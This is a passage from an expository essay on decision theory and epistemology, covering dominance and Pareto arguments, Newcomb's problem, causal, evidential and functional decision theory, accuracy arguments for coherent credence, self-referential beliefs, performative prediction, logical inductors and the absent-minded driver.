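|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If the state is the copy's move, defecting is a Pareto improvement because it earns 1 more in each column. But if we define the states by whether the copy makes the same move, "the same" is the only possible state, and cooperating earns 2 while defecting earns 1. Savage's framework allows either table, as in Newcomb's problem.

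A causal theorist uses the table with the copy's move. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent should defect whatever p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating here as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but doesn't help. An evidential theorist gives the copy's cooperation probability 1 given that the agent cooperates and probability 0 given that the agent defects, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

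Two kinds of Pareto improvement also conflict here. For each agent, defecting is a Pareto improvement across states. But if both agents defect, they get 1 each, and moving to joint cooperation would be a Pareto improvement across people. Demski's parallel between states and people holds for the proof of the theorem, but following the Pareto principle for one can mean violating it for the other.

Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal theorist varies one agent's move while holding the other's constant, although it is logically impossible for their moves to differ. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed later, the agent treats itself as choosing the output of its decision procedure, which is the same wherever the procedure runs, including inside the copy. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets 2, and if it is "defect", each gets 1. In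 Newcomb's problem, a predictor who runs the agent's procedure has reached the same answer as the agent, so a functional theorist takes one box.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's move with probability q, an evidential theorist values cooperating at 2q and defecting at q + 3(1 − q), and so cooperates if q is above 3/4. Soares and Fallenstein would cooperate with a player who matches 90 per cent of the time, since cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. A functional theorist also has to know why the moves match. If the players tend to agree because they reason alike, changing the output of one's reasoning would probably change the other's move too. It would not if they agree because some gene makes people cooperative, as in the smoker's case. So functional and evidential theorists agree about copies but can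 disagree about other kinds of correlation. All three theories favour defecting if someone can reprogram one agent between the copying and the game, because the reprogrammed agent is no longer a copy.

Soares and Fallenstein also have an example against the evidential theory. An agent believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then demands $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In millions of dollars, the payoffs of the two policies are:

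| | No scandal | Scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −100 | −150 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | −150 |

Refusing is a Pareto improvement, and there is nothing wrong with the table, since the scandal does not depend on the policy in any sense. Yet an evidential theorist who has just received the demand will pay. Given the demand, paying is evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is evidence that there is one, so the choice seems to be between losing 100 and losing 150. The tickle defence is no help, because the correlation comes from the researcher's rule for sending the demand and not from a desire that the agent could notice. (An evidential theorist who could commit to a policy before any demand arrived would refuse, and this is one motive for updateless choice.)

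### Dominance made safe

Using Lewis's dependency hypotheses as the states may answer the objection that the agent can influence the state, because any influence the agent has is already part of each state. If act a leads to a better outcome than act b under every dependency hypothesis, then a would in fact lead to a better outcome, since one of the hypotheses is true and the agent can't change which one. This follows without assigning probabilities, and the complete class theorem applies again with dependency hypotheses as its states.

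It works well for the three bets. The danger there was that whoever offers them might see which bet the agent ends up holding and then choose the world that is worse for it. We can write this as another column:

| | First world, whatever the agent holds | Second world, whatever the agent holds | The worse world for the bet held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take (2,2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin for (1,10) or (10,1) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |

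The coin is no longer a Pareto improvement on (2,2). If the hostile column has probability r and the others are equally likely, the coin has an expected value of 5.5(1 − r) + r, which is less than 2 if r is above 7/9. A Bayesian agent that considers the hostile column this likely can therefore take (2,2).

But somebody has to decide which columns belong in the table. If we allowed every conceivable pattern of dependence, one act would dominate another only if its worst possible outcome were at least as good as the other's best, and Pareto arguments would hardly ever apply. They have force only because we leave some patterns out. Nobody objects to leaving out the possibility that studying causes the student to fail. Newcomb's problem is harder:

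| | Full either way | Empty either way | Full only if you take one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A causal theorist who is sure that the choice cannot influence the prediction leaves out the last column, and taking both boxes is then a Pareto improvement. If the column is included with probability r, taking one box gains 999,000 there and loses 1,000 elsewhere, so it is better when r is above 1 in 1,000. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar conclusion without the calculation. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice did not affect what was in the second box, but would have reason to take only one if they could not rule out an influence.

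A functional theorist keeps the last column for a different reason. The predictor has worked out what the agent's procedure would do, so if the procedure had a different output, the contents of the box would be different too. This theorist thinks the columns "full either way" and "empty either way" describe something impossible, at least if the predictor never errs. Causal theorists will object that the box was full or empty before the agent started deliberating. But Spohn, a philosopher who works with causal models, shows that even the causal approach leaves room for argument. He includes the agent's own decision situation in the causal model, and on that basis he defends taking one box and cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma without supposing any mysterious causes.

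Evidential theorists can accept the causal theorist's columns and still reject the conclusion. Even if no act influences which dependency hypothesis is true, taking one box is evidence that the box is full, so they give the column "full either way" a higher probability conditional on taking one box than on taking both. They will accept an argument from dominance only if the columns are probabilistically independent of the act, as in the accuracy table. So using dependency hypotheses as columns justifies dominance reasoning only to someone who already agrees that causal dependence is the relevant kind. We can't use the Pareto principle to establish this, because we have to settle the columns before we can say what is a Pareto improvement. *Tournament Decision Theory* describes the dispute between causal and evidential theorists as unresolved, and Lewis acknowledged that many philosophers who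 understood the issues very well disagreed with him.

Causal theorists face a further difficulty even after they have chosen their columns. Joyce discusses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan in which you can shoot a bad king. Three people in ten have a brain lesion that would make them miss. People with the lesion shoot 70 per cent of the time, and people without it 10 per cent of the time. Shooting has utility −10 if you have the lesion and 10 if you do not, while refraining has utility 0. The lesion does not depend causally on what you do, and neither act dominates. At a probability of 0.3 for the lesion, shooting is worth 7 − 3 = 4, so you should apparently shoot. But deciding to shoot is evidence that you have the lesion. The probability of the lesion rises to 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, and shooting is now worth −5. If you decide to refrain, the probability falls to 0.125, shooting is worth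 7.5, and you will wish you had shot.

Joyce replies that a causal theorist should act only on beliefs that already take account of what the agent is inclined to do. In this case deliberation ends when the agent assigns the lesion a probability of 1/2. Both acts are then worth 0, so either is rational. This position is coherent, but the probabilities that guide the choice now come from the deliberation rather than from a prior the agent had before it started. The agent's inclination also changes only the probability it assigns to the lesion, whereas Garrabrant's objection concerns beliefs that can change the facts they are about.

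## Beliefs that affect their own truth

Garrabrant uses the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" to show how a belief can change the fact it is about. Thinking the sentence unlikely makes it true, and thinking it likely makes it false.

Everyday beliefs can also affect their own truth. One of Garrabrant's readers gave the example of "I am confident", because believing it changes how you carry yourself and how other people treat you. The same reader recalled a game where players bet on a prediction market after hearing that the best strategy is always to write down your true probability. This advice works for most questions, but it fails if the question is whether the last bet will be under 50 per cent.

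### Past, future and neither

Garrabrant pictures the world as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend directly on it. The agent is one of the nodes. If a path of arrows leads from the agent to a fact, the fact is in the agent's future. If a path leads from the fact to the agent, the fact is in the agent's past. A fact with no path in either direction is space-like separated from the agent. (The term comes from relativity, where it describes two events so far apart that not even light could get from one to the other.)

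The arrows follow the order of computation rather than clock time. If you work out the facts one at a time, each after the facts it depends on, you have to work out the agent's past before the agent and its future afterwards, but you can work out space-like separated facts before or after the agent. An ancient battle that makes no difference to the agent's reasoning or observations is therefore space-like separated from it. A prediction of the agent's choice may be in the agent's future even if someone wrote it down yesterday, because the predictor had to work out what the agent would do. In the 2021 AXRP interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says that Newcomb's problem feels like a loop only because logical time and physical time seem to run in different directions.

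His argument of July 2018 has five premises:

1. The agent knows the facts in its past, because those are what it observes, so it needs no probabilities for them.
2. It doesn't know the facts in its future or the facts that are space-like separated from it.
3. The reason to use Bayesian probabilities for unknown facts is that anyone who doesn't is missing a Pareto improvement, namely other beliefs that would predict better in every world.
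4. That reason assumes that the facts are the same whatever the agent believes.
5. Facts in the agent's future may depend on what it believes.

He concludes that our reasons for liking Bayesian probability do not apply to our uncertainty about things in our future. Bayesian beliefs about such things may be mistaken, or they may be fine but lack this particular defence.

Garrabrant hedged several steps. He wasn't sure that it makes sense to speak of knowing something you control, and wondered whether this is "just a type error", or a confusion of categories. He suggested that when an agent observes or controls only part of a fact, it may be possible to split the fact into separate nodes, and he linked this difficulty to whether the tickle defence works. He also kept Bayesian reasoning for much of the future. For instance, the buyer's profit on the factory lot depends partly on whether the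 buyer accepts the lot and partly on how many units are defective. The buyer does not influence the number of defective units, so it should still use Bayes' rule to estimate that number, and will predict its profit better by doing so.

### Why incoherent beliefs predict worse

The third premise rests on a theorem about credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The agent in the Dutch book example had a credence of 0.6 that it would rain and 0.6 that it wouldn't. These credences are called incoherent because they don't add up to 1. Their inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This gives 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case, so they are certain to be more accurate.

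Any incoherent pair has an improvement like this. Call the credences x and y, and let e = x + y − 1 be the amount by which they add up to too much (or too little, if e is negative). Subtract e/2 from each. If the claim is true, the squared error was (1 − x)² + y² and is now (1 − x + e/2)² + (y − e/2)². Multiplying out, the change is

e(1 − x − y) + e²/2 = −e² + e²/2 = −e²/2.

The change is the same if the claim is false. In the rain example e is 0.2, so the error falls by 0.02.

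The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) credits the general theorem to several people, including Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage, and Joel Predd and colleagues. The theorem covers any finite collection of claims and many measures of accuracy besides squared error. The measure must vary continuously with the credences and be strictly proper, which means that someone with coherent credences always expects them to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, which is why the person forecasting a coin toss did best by announcing their own probability. Given such a measure, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every state, and no coherent set has a Pareto improvement.

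Joyce used a theorem of this kind in 1998 to argue that rational credences must be coherent. He assumed that accuracy is what ultimately makes credences good, and that it is irrational to hold credences when others are certain to be more accurate. His argument resembles the one from the complete class theorem, with credences in place of policies and accuracy in place of utility, but it doesn't need a coin flip, because someone undecided between two credences can adopt one halfway between them.

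The argument depends on how one measures accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives an example with three claims, exactly one of which is true. If we add up the gaps between credences and truth values without squaring them, credences of 1/3 in each claim have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Credences of 0 in all three have a total error of only 1, although they are incoherent. Defenders of the argument therefore have to justify using squared error or another strictly proper measure.

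### A claim that is true only if you doubt it

The theorem compares credences within each state, so the truth of the claim has to stay fixed while the credences change. In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie examined cases where a claim's truth depends on the agent's credence in it. Carr reports in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that Caie used these cases to argue that incoherent credences can be rational.

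Take a claim that is true exactly when your credence in it is below 0.5. Here are some pairs of credences you might adopt:

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | The claim is then | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | false | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |
| 0 | 1 | true | 2 |

The incoherent pair at the top of the table has the smallest error of all possible pairs. The claim is true if your credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so that credence is always off by at least 0.5 and contributes at least 0.25 to the error. In the top pair, the credence in the negation adds no further error. In a coherent pair, the credence in the negation is off by the same amount as the credence in the claim, so the total error is at least 0.50.

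Suppose your credence is 0.5 in a claim and 1 in its negation, so that they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Under the theorem, the correction is to lower each by 0.25, which would reduce your error by 0.125 if the claim's truth value stayed the same. But lowering your credence in the claim to 0.25 makes the claim true, so your error rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

The student's exam table had a similar fault, which we repaired by making the columns describe how passing depends on studying. We can do the same here, but it doesn't help the Bayesian. The truth of the claim depends on your credence in only one way, so the table has only one column, and in that column the incoherent pair does better than every coherent one. The Pareto principle applies again, but now it implies that you should choose the incoherent pair.

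In a more extreme example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mind reader controls whether a claim is true. If your credences are 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, the mind reader makes the claim true, and your squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If you hold any other credences, the mind reader makes the claim false when your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Your error is then at least 0.25, or at least 0.50 if your credences are coherent. The incoherent credences do best only because the mind reader rewards them.

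### Emily and the children

Coherent beliefs can also gain accuracy in ways that seem irrational. Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* discusses a case by Hilary Greaves, also from 2013. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − 0.5x. Emily must choose a credence that there is a child in front of her and, for each of the other ten, a credence that the child will come out.

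If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, x is 1 and each of the ten children in the summerhouse has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each of them is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whether or not the child comes out, so her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, x is 0 and all ten will come out. She can predict this with certainty, so her only error is about the child she sees, and the total is 1. With four children in the summerhouse the two totals would be equal, and with fewer her total error would be lower if she believed what she saw.

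Emily accepts a false belief about the child in front of her in order to be right about ten other things. Most people would say that this is irrational. A different measure of accuracy would not solve the problem, since Konek and Levinstein note that one can construct a case like Emily's for any measure. According to them, Greaves concluded that accuracy-based theories, at least, cannot capture our intuitive idea of rational belief.

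### Fit or effects

Konek and Levinstein disagree with Greaves. They distinguish between the act of adopting a credence, which we judge by what it brings about, and the state of having it, which we judge by how well it fits the world. They illustrate this with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in the record, and nobody would correct it by swapping the margarine for butter.

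To compare two sets of credences in this way, the agent estimates how inaccurate each would be in the world as it now takes the world to be. In ordinary cases the estimate for a set of credences q is

Σ c(w) × I(q, w), summed over the states w,

where c(w) is the agent's present credence in state w and I(q, w) is the inaccuracy of q in that state. The same c(w) applies to every q, so the calculation leaves out any effect that adopting q would have on the facts.

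Suppose Emily has taken the bribe. Konek and Levinstein point out that she knows of a more accurate set of credences, which gives 1 to the child in front of her as well as to the other ten. She also knows that if she adopted it, the ten would no longer be certain to come out, and she would be less accurate than she is now. They conclude that taking the bribe was the best act for someone who wants only accuracy, but that Emily is irrational to hold the resulting belief.

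They say that their treatment extends to Caie's cases, but it has an awkward consequence there. Suppose you have credence 0.5 in the claim and 1 in its negation, and you know this. You can then tell that the claim is false, so credences of 0 and 1 would fit the facts exactly. But adopting them makes the claim true, so the credences that fit are now 1 and 0, and adopting those makes it false again. Every pair you move to is coherent, but you can never settle on one as long as you know your own credences.

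According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, another defender of the accuracy argument, instead accept that the argument supports coherence only where the facts do not depend on the credences. They use causal decision theory in place of dominance, and they accept that only the incoherent credences are rational in the mind reader's example. Their position is close to Garrabrant's view. Caie and the philosopher Selim Berker give up the accuracy argument altogether.

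Carr presents the choice as a dilemma. If we judge credences by how accurate they would be if we adopted them, we can say that rational belief aims at the truth, but we have to give up coherence in some cases. If we hold the facts fixed, we can keep coherence, but we can no longer explain why it matters. Carr holds the facts fixed, but says that this choice still has to be justified. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, likewise think that epistemic decision theory has confused two projects. They argue that Propriety, a norm that many of the field's results assume, cannot be true in the project they think the field should pursue.

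The dilemma also arises for beliefs that make themselves true. In Carr's example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you'll do one. If your credence is n, your expected squared error is n(1 − n)² + (1 − n)n² = n(1 − n). This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so if all you want is accuracy, you should be certain either that you will succeed or that you will fail. Greaves finds this intuitive, but Carr does not. If your earlier credence in success, conditional on what the teacher has now told you, was 0.5, updating by Bayes' rule makes your new credence 0.5. Your chance of success will then be 0.5, but any other credence would also have matched the chance.

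Judging beliefs by fit is a reasonable account of what a belief is for, but it gives up what attracted Demski to Pareto arguments, which is that the critic helps the person being criticised. Someone who moves from Caie's incoherent pair to a coherent one ends up less accurate, so the critic needs some other reason to recommend the change.

### What Garrabrant's readers objected to

One reader of Garrabrant's post called it "completely wrong at all levels". This reader had studied Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability as an extension of ordinary logic, and observed that time does not appear in any of the theorems behind Bayesian probability.

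The reader also disputed the first premise, because we don't know everything in our past. For example, if someone tosses a coin in front of you and covers it, the result is in your past, but you don't know it. Garrabrant could answer that the result is space-like separated from you while it stays covered, since it has not affected what you observe.

But he conceded that he could not cleanly separate the parts of his past that he knows from the parts he doesn't. His example is a coin whose chance of heads someone has picked at random between 0 and 1. You see some of the tosses. The coin's bias affects what you see, so it is in your past, but you don't know it. If you have seen seven heads in ten tosses, Bayes' rule gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, but the bias could still be almost anything. The first premise is therefore false as stated. The conclusion mostly survives, because your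 beliefs don't affect the coin's bias and the usual reasons for using Bayesian probabilities apply to it. The conclusion relies on the distinction between facts that depend on you and facts that don't, so it doesn't require a sharp line between known and unknown facts.

The reader also objected that our beliefs don't affect most of the future. They have no effect, for example, on the date when the Sun will swallow the Earth. By Garrabrant's definition, though, that date isn't in our future, because no path leads from us to it. The objection is therefore partly about the meaning of "future", but it is a useful reminder that his argument leaves Bayesian reasoning intact for many questions about what will happen.

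A more serious objection is that Bayesians can handle beliefs that affect the facts by including the agent in the model. This clearly works for an onlooker. If you think I am equally likely to have a credence of 0.4 or 0.6 in Caie's claim, you should give the claim a probability of 1/2, and you can do so coherently. I can also assign coherent probabilities to hypotheses about how the facts depend on my credences. But this doesn't require my credences in the facts themselves to be coherent. In Caie's case, I can be certain which of these hypotheses is correct, and the most accurate credences open to me are still incoherent.

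In the 2021 interview, Garrabrant discusses a further difficulty with his network. An agent chooses by predicting what will follow from its choice, so the prediction affects the choice, which affects what actually follows. If we treat the prediction and the outcome as the same fact, the arrows form a loop, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. Garrabrant suspects that such loops come from confusing a fact with a rougher copy of it. An agent can't contain a complete prediction of its own reasoning, because the prediction would have to fit inside that reasoning, and the agent could also look at the prediction and do the opposite. So he puts the rough version earlier in logical time and the detailed version later. On this view, whether something is in your past or your future can depend on how detailed your description of it is.

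### Predicting your own choice

Garrabrant's doubt about whether you can know what you control resembles a view Spohn argued for in the 1970s, that a theory of choice should not include the agent's probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a similar view, saying that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument for this view concerns bets. Suppose you are choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth $1 more to you. You would pay up to $9 for a ticket that pays $10 if you drink coffee, because you could buy it and then drink coffee. You would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if you drink tea. Read as probabilities, these prices are 0.9 and 1, which is far from coherent. Yet no bookmaker can exploit you, because once you hold one ticket you will not pay much for the other. The prices measure how much it would take to change your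 mind, not what you expect to do.

People do seem able to predict their own choices. Carr notes that you typically believe you will do what you intend, and that on some views you can't intend to do something without believing you will do it. Spohn and Levi could reply that such beliefs come after deliberation, when there is no longer a choice to make. But Joyce's treatment of the bad king requires the agent to assign probabilities to their own acts while still deliberating.

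The complete class theorem doesn't need such probabilities, because its prior covers only the states. If Spohn and Levi are right, this is not a flaw. But it is harder to do without probabilities for facts that you only partly control. Carr mentions a case of Berker's in which a patient will recover if she believes she will, although 80 per cent of people with her illness don't recover. She may need a probability of recovery to decide whether to book a holiday, and her recovery is not just up to her, as drinking tea is. One reader of Garrabrant's post thought that the idea of an agent making a choice breaks down once its private deliberation affects the outcome. The reader suggested asking instead which beliefs an earlier self should have committed to.

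### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Public forecasts raise the same problem when people act on them. If a well-known analyst announces that a bank is likely to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Researchers call this performative prediction.

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasters who are rewarded according to a proper scoring rule and whose forecasts can affect the outcome. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. They found that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

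A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that if the analyst announces a probability q of failure, the bank will fail with probability 0.2 + 0.5q. The only fixed point is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected squared error of announcing q is

(0.2 + 0.5q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.5q)q² = 0.2 + 0.1q.

At the fixed point this is 0.24, but it falls to 0.20 if the analyst announces 0. The bank then still has a 20 per cent chance of failing, so the announcement is false by the analyst's own lights. It scores better because it makes the outcome easier to predict. (Something forecast at 40 per cent is harder to get right than something with a 20 per cent chance, even if the forecast for the latter is somewhat off.)

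A different scoring rule can make the analyst's forecast more honest. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast has a limited effect on them, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible in general. They also considered dropping the requirement that the forecast score best, and requiring only that the forecaster would not want to change it if its effects stayed the same. Forecasts that meet this weaker requirement are fixed points, for the same reason that judging beliefs by fit leads to fixed points.

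In later work, Rubi Hudson considers experts who advise a decision-maker and are rewarded according to how much better they predict than their rivals. An expert who steers the decision towards an option with predictable results gains nothing, because the rivals can predict those results more easily too.

### Logical inductors

Garrabrant ended his argument with a remark about logical inductors, which he and several colleagues had introduced in 2016. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises those probabilities as it proves more sentences. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a sentence turns out to be true, and the price of a share is the sentence's probability. A program counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only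 a limited amount.

Sentences in such a market can refer to their own prices. For each day, there is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 1/2." If the price were reliably well below 1/2, the sentence would be true, and a trader could make money by buying it every day. If the price were reliably well above 1/2, a trader could make money by selling. So the price approaches 1/2 over time. It can still be slightly above or below 1/2 on any particular day, but no efficient trader can profit from guessing which.

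Garrabrant said that logical inductors "do not feel entirely Bayesian", and suggested that sentences like this one might be the reason. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could never settle on a probability for such a sentence, as Caie's claim showed. A logical inductor can settle close to 1/2 because it remains uncertain whether its own price is above or below 1/2.

The prices of a sentence and its negation also come to add up to 1, so a logical inductor ends up close to 0.5 and 0.5 rather than at Caie's more accurate pair. This is because traders make money by correcting wrong prices, not by making a sentence easier to predict. Logical induction therefore shows that beliefs about self-referential sentences can be close to coherent. But its standard is that nobody should be able to exploit the market, which is closer to a Dutch book argument than to an argument from Pareto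 improvements.

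## When mixing policies no longer averages their payoffs

Beliefs that affect their own truth cause problems for arguments about accuracy. The complete class theorem is about policies rather than credences, and an agent's influence can make it fail at a different point, even if none of the states depends on the agent.

The hard half of the theorem, that every undominated policy has a prior under which it is optimal, depends on premise 3, that a mixture's payoff in every state is the average of its parts' payoffs. Without this premise, the attainable set need not be convex, so the separating hyperplane may not exist. The premise holds as long as the payoff in each state depends only on what the agent ends up doing. If someone responds to the policy itself, including its use of a coin flip, the agent may earn more or less than the average.

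Lewis's dependency hypotheses do not solve this problem. They make premise 5 hold, because the agent has no influence over which hypothesis is true. But under one of these hypotheses, a predictor might treat people who toss coins differently from everyone else, and then a mixture's payoff is not the average of the payoffs of the policies it mixes.

### An undominated bet that fits no prior

Suppose the agent again chooses between (2,2), (1,10) and (10,1), and nothing it does affects which world is actual. Before it chooses, a predictor works out how it will choose and pays it nothing if it is going to randomise. (Newcomb's predictor has a similar rule.) The attainable set now contains only the three bets and (0,0).

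No available policy dominates (2,2). The bet (1,10) is worse in the first world, (10,1) is worse in the second, and the coin toss that used to be worth (5.5, 5.5) now pays nothing. Yet (2,2) is still not optimal under any prior, so the hard half of the theorem is false in this case. The payoffs of the three bets have not changed, and in the drawing the point halfway between (1,10) and (10,1) still lies above and to the right of (2,2). Any line that separates (2,2) from the better points therefore leaves at least one of the other bets on the same side as those points.

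The easy half is still true, because its proof never mixes two policies. The proof needs only premise 5, that the states do not respond to the policy. An agent that thinks the worlds equally likely and takes (1,10) is therefore still choosing an undominated policy.

So being a Bayesian is still permissible, but the theorem no longer shows that it is required. Someone who takes (2,2) is not passing up a Pareto improvement.

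Demski's idea of putting the coin into the states does not help either. In the state where the first world is actual and the coin lands heads, simply taking (1,10) earns 1. The policy of taking (1,10) on heads and (10,1) on tails earns 0 in that state, even though the agent takes the same bet, because the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done on tails. Demski's argument for the independence axiom assumed that this could not happen, since it had the agent improve what it gets on heads without changing what it gets on tails.

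A predictor that tolerates some randomness, which may be more realistic, can also leave (2,2) undominated. Suppose it simulates the agent three times and pays only if all three runs lead to the same bet. A fair coin passes this test a quarter of the time, so it is worth 5.5/4 = 1.375 in either world. A coin that picks (1,10) nine times in ten passes 73 per cent of the time, but it averages only 1.9 in the first world if paid, so it is worth about 1.39 there. No mixture earns more than 2 in both worlds, so (2,2) is still undominated. With two simulations instead of three, the fair coin would be worth 2.75 and would dominate (2,2) again.

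The failure also matters less if the agent makes many decisions. Suppose it faces the three bets twice, the same world settles both rounds, and the predictor penalizes only randomization. Taking (2,2) both times earns 4 in total. Taking (1,10) the first time and (10,1) the second earns 11 in either world, without randomizing. An agent with many similar decisions can get much of the benefit of mixing by varying its choices, so the gap in the theorem matters most for large, one-time decisions.

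The proof still works when mixtures earn more than the average. It only requires that, for any two policies and any t, some available policy does at least as well as their weighted average in every state. We can add to the attainable set every point that some attainable point matches or beats in every state. The enlarged set is convex and still contains no point that beats the undominated policy in every state, so a hyperplane separates it from the points that do, as before.

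### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give a well-known example of a mixture that earns more than the average of the policies it mixes. A man in a bar is planning his midnight drive home. To get home, he needs to take the second highway exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

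If he plans to exit he gets 0, and if he plans to continue he gets 1. But suppose that at each intersection he continues with probability p. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

He has to randomise separately at each intersection. If he tossed a coin once in the bar and stuck to the result, his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1, which is less than the 1 he gets by always continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that separate randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice without knowing it. They credit this result to a 1957 paper by Isbell.

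The driver's payoff depends on his policy as a whole because he may have to apply it twice, even though nobody predicts what he will do. The LessWrong post *absent minded driver dilemma* points out that his two decisions are correlated only because his memory is imperfect.

The driver is not a counterexample to the complete class theorem. He knows all the relevant facts about the road when he makes his plan, so there is only one state, and the policy that earns most in it is trivially Bayes-optimal. But forgetfulness can also make mixtures earn less than the average. Suppose, to invent another case, that an agent has to press one of three buttons twice, and forgets the first press before the second. Pressing the same button both times earns (1,10) for the first button, (10,1) for the second and (3,3) for the third, where each pair gives the payoffs in two possible worlds. Pressing two different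 buttons earns nothing. If the agent tosses a fair coin between the first two buttons at each press, its presses match half the time, so it earns 2.75 on average in either world. This doesn't dominate (3,3), and neither does any other mixture. But whatever the prior, pressing one of the first two buttons twice has an expected payoff of at least 5.5, so again no prior makes (3,3) optimal.

Piccione and Rubinstein were more interested in what happens when the driver reaches an intersection. Suppose he had planned to continue. He thinks he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting seems worth 2, while continuing is worth 1. He wants to change his plan, although he has learnt nothing unexpected. Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives probability 0.6 to being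 at the first. If he holds that probability fixed, he would now do best to continue with probability 1/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. Whether or not they are right, 4/3 is the most any plan made in the bar can earn.

### Learning when the policy matters

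Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) show in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that experience may not lead an agent to the best policy when payoffs depend on the policy. Their first example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, when nobody else on the road can tell which kind of day it is. Careful days will probably look better, because the car has fewer accidents and loses little time. But if a type of car always drives carefully, other drivers learn this and cut in front of it. The experiment therefore overestimates how well always driving carefully would do.

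Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate each action's payoff and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action it still takes must be best given that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x with which the agent takes one box. Taking one box then earns 10x on average, and taking both earns 10x + 5. Whatever x is, taking both looks better by 5, so this is the only policy that the learner can settle on if it keeps trying both actions. At that point x is 0 and it earns 5. But the policy as a whole earns

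x(10x) + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

which rises to 10 if the agent always takes one box. There is only one state here, so the learner has settled on a dominated policy. It never discovers this, because it compares single actions while its policy stays the same, and a Pareto improvement would require it to change the policy.

In Death in Damascus, another of their examples, Death predicts the agent's probabilities of going to each of two cities and uses the same probabilities to choose where to wait. An agent that goes to Damascus with probability x therefore survives with probability 2x(1 − x). It always dies if it always goes to the same city, but survives half the time if it tosses a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best never settles on a policy, because it cannot keep choosing each city half the time. Bell and colleagues also construct a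 problem with three actions in which even learners that adjust their probabilities gradually fail to settle. The only ratifiable policy chooses each action equally often, but a learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away again.

The learners sometimes succeed. In simulations of a lopsided Death in Damascus, gradual learners reliably found the best policy as long as they reduced their experimenting slowly enough. Most of the theory also assumes that payoffs change continuously with the policy, which holds for the predictor who runs three simulations but not for the one who cancels the payment at the first sign of randomness.

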